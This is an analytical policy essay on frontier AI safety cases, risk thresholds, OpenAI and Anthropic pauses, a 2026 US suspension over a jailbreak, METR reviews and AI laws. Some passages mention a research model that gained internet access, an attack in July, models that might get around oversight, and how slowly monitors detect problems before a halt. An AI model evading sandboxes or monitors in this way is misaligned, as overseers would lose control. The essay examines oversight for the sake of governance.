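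Past releases can't provide that reason. If developers had released 200 comparable models without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk of one from the next model would be 1.5%, or 3,000 times the limit. The next model will also be more capable, so 1.5% is too low a bound.

A safety case can reach a low probability of catastrophe by multiplying higher probabilities. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that an agent attempts a catastrophic attack, a 1-in-50 chance that its sandbox fails, and a 1-in-40 chance that the monitors then miss the attack. If the three events are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 200,000. Testers could plausibly measure the last two probabilities, but they would struggle to show that the sandbox and monitor failures are independent.

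The argument may also contain a mistake. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that it is sound, and that if it isn't, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possible mistake alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, twice the whole allowance. Reviewers have had good reason to be less than 99% sure. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

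Current evidence could support a figure of 1 in 200,000 for a weak model, but not for a frontier model. People can be very sure, for example, that a chatbot from 2022 won't shut down a country's hospitals. A regulator who required that figure for frontier models would in effect ban new ones, unless it accepted developers' own calculations, which would be guesses.

Limits on smaller harms would be easier to check. Developers can count unauthorised intrusions into outside systems during monitored use, so a regulator could set a limit of, say, one per 10 million agent tasks. Such a limit wouldn't cap the chance of a catastrophe, but a developer that couldn't meet it couldn't credibly claim to meet the stricter limit on that chance.

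### How companies used their thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and for help with new kinds. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for existing weapons, but still released it. Once a model crosses such a threshold, the developer has to show that safeguards will prevent it from giving that help, rather than that it is unable to.

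In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. It based this partly on the 16-hour experiment with bacteriophages and other problems, but reasonable people could read the mixed results either way. A threshold would restrain a developer more if, before the experiment, the developer published which scores would count as crossing it.

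OpenAI's threshold for hacking did interrupt its work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further protections (Fortune, 2026). It paused part of its work for two weeks, its first pause in AI development over safety.

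This counts in favour of thresholds, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to ignore its own. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023. Astra models have since gone on sale. OpenAI published no condition for ending the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because it had solved the problem or because it wasn't willing to wait longer than two weeks.

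Anthropic made the opposite decision that month. It cited its 186-page risk report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ, or each may have judged its own situation in the way that suited it.

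OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

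OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Giving the order may take much longer, because staff have up to 30 minutes to check a serious alert, and those 30 minutes start only after a problem is detected. A safety case that cited the 35 seconds would need evidence about detection, which was the slow part in July.

OpenAI now wants AI companies to adopt the same safety thresholds, so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind its rivals. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before continuing, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify where that threshold lies or how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both questions are hard, and rival companies would have to agree on the answers.

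### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

The US government's directive of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed no published standard of evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed how Anthropic had responded to problems with the release.

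Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model. The evidence supports this, since by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, which is much worse, in every system it had tested. All of those systems would fail such a standard, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

A better question is how much a jailbroken model adds to what criminals can already get. Anthropic tested this and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders could repeat them.

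Comparing each model only with its predecessors has a drawback, however. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing danger. After 20 releases the danger could be

$$1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$$

times what it was at the start, although every release passed. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, which is one reason to want risk limits even when nobody can measure them well.

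The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI had tested it. The classifier also flags innocent coding requests more often. Neither the government nor Anthropic has said whether blocking 95% would have been enough, or what would have happened if someone had found a second narrow jailbreak on 29 June.

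Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The technique from June would probably score low on the first two. It might score high on ease of use, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Companies would still have to agree how to weigh these scores, and those drafting the scale have an interest in the result.

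Officials took a different approach with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, asking the company to stagger its release and approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes this as a request to limit the model to vetted partners. A staggered release is milder than a recall, but customers still could not know what evidence would allow the model to be released to everyone.

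### What outside reviewers can see

METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how much an outside reviewer can learn, and how much depends on the company. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it defined in its August risk report as roughly doubling the pace. In the public version, the company reported a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

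In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have known how close that judgment was without access to the private version of the risk report.

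METR also spent 11 weeks measuring the pace of research and development (R&D) at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so these data would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. The policy has to specify what happens when it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed.

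*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, which is sensible for a danger that could arrive quickly. Still, the company reached this conclusion only five days after METR published.

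The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. This is hard to dismiss, because publishing ways to speed up AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting evidence that embarrassed it, and readers can't tell whether that happened here.

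METR's access has varied considerably between reviews. For a pilot study early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For its much more limited assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.

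| Review | What METR could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, February–March 2026 | Their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning | A pilot with a one-month window |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | The model itself, on 38 hard tasks, and a little information from Anthropic | The tasks could not establish a ceiling on its ability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and 10 working days with the model | Most of the evidence came from the developer |
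| R&D at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data on models, computing and staff, and about 15 interviews | No unrestricted access, and most of the key evidence redacted |

A confidential government reviewer with legal powers could check the redacted evidence without handing it to rivals, provided the government kept it secure and employed people who understood it. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors routinely read documents that the public and competitors can't. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and to subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

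### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to assess and disclose risks, but none sets a maximum chance of catastrophe. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that described such a risk honestly and followed its own framework could still release the model without breaking this law.

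New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, which the governor's amendments removed, was the closest either state came to requiring evidence of safety before release.

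The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can restrict a model or order its recall. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it must define the level of risk they will accept, judge each model against it, and report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. This process is close to a safety case, except that the company sets its own risk limit.

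One company document can serve both systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" risk to mean both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the European category. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight. Covering internal use matters because a law that applied only to products would have missed the attack in July.

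Bills in the US Congress would require more. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. A construction halt would be easy to verify, but it would apply equally to careful and reckless developers and wouldn't affect models running in existing data centres.

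International commitments are vaguer. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate and what result would stop a release. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. He left governments to decide how much risk to tolerate, what the overseers could inspect, and whether they could block anything. The US and China did not sign the Paris Call, and a framework without them would leave out the developers of nearly all the leading models.

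### Two objections to asking for more

Some critics think it is unreasonable to demand proof of safety before release, because nobody has ever proved a technology safe in advance and people die because of delays. Doctors used anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they worked, and patients who waited for certainty would have had surgery without them. If an AI model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, delaying its release by six months would lead to 50,000 deaths that it could have prevented.

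Those deaths belong in the calculation. Against them stand the lives that a delay might save. If the danger is an event that kills all 8 billion people, a six-month delay saves more lives than it costs whenever it reduces the chance of that event by more than

$$\frac{50{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{160{,}000}.$$

If the danger is an attack that kills a million people, the delay has to reduce the chance of that attack by 5 percentage points, a large reduction. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree about what would be lost by waiting but disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be.

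The delay also has to reduce the risk. Six months might justify losing 50,000 lives if spent on red-teaming, repairing hospital software and improving monitoring, but not if spent only waiting. Staged release can reduce the harm from delay by giving medical researchers the model before everyone else. The objection to delay applies mainly to demands for proof, because a safety case or a threshold requires less than certainty, as drug regulators do.

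The opposite complaint is that developers judge their own work. A company typically writes the threshold, designs the test, grades it, and profits if the model passes. Even in good faith, staff who have spent a year on a model will find it easier to think of reasons why a worrying result doesn't count. Anthropic described an estimate of just under two as "not yet by a factor of 2", which is the kind of wording that results.

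Letting a government decide doesn't guarantee better judgement. In June officials took a model away from all its users over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Aviation has had the opposite problem, with the US regulator delegating much of the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, partly because Boeing had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

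Developers will probably keep doing most of the testing, because they have the models, the computers and the people. That makes the questions of who sets the pass mark, and when, more important. An outside body could set it before testing begins, choose some of the tests, read the evidence that the company redacts for everyone else, and have the legal power to stop a release. METR has had some of this access at Anthropic's invitation, but it had no power to block any of the models it reviewed.
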